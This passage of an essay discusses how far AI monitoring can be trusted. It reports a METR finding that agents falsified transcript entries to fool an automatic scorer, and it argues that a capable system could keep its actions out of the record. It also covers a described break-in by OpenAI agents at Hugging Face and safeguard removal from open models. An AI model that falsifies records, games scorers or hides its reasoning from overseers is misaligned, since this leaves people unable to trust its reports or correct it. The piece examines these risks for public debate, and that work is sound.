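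The readings also differ on how much anyone can trust the monitoring. METR found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A machine that is merely unreliable leaves its mistakes in the record, but one that is good at getting past checks may learn to keep them out, making the record least useful when people need it most. Marcus was furious that Astra does more of its reasoning without writing it down. His anger makes most sense if he fears, as do the people he calls doomers, that a capable system could deliberately do something that nobody would see.

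Marcus and his opponents could agree on liability, because a court could order OpenAI to pay Hugging Face for the break-in without deciding whether OpenAI's agents were unreliable or too capable. After the break-in, Marcus wrote that the industry would slow down only if companies were held responsible for the harm they cause.

None of these remedies would do much about models that anyone can download. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), experts said that such models would be able to repeat the attack within months, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called removing their safeguards "trivial". But Marcus noted that Chinese models of this kind had helped Hugging Face limit the attack, and he found it hard to say whether they make such attacks worse on balance.
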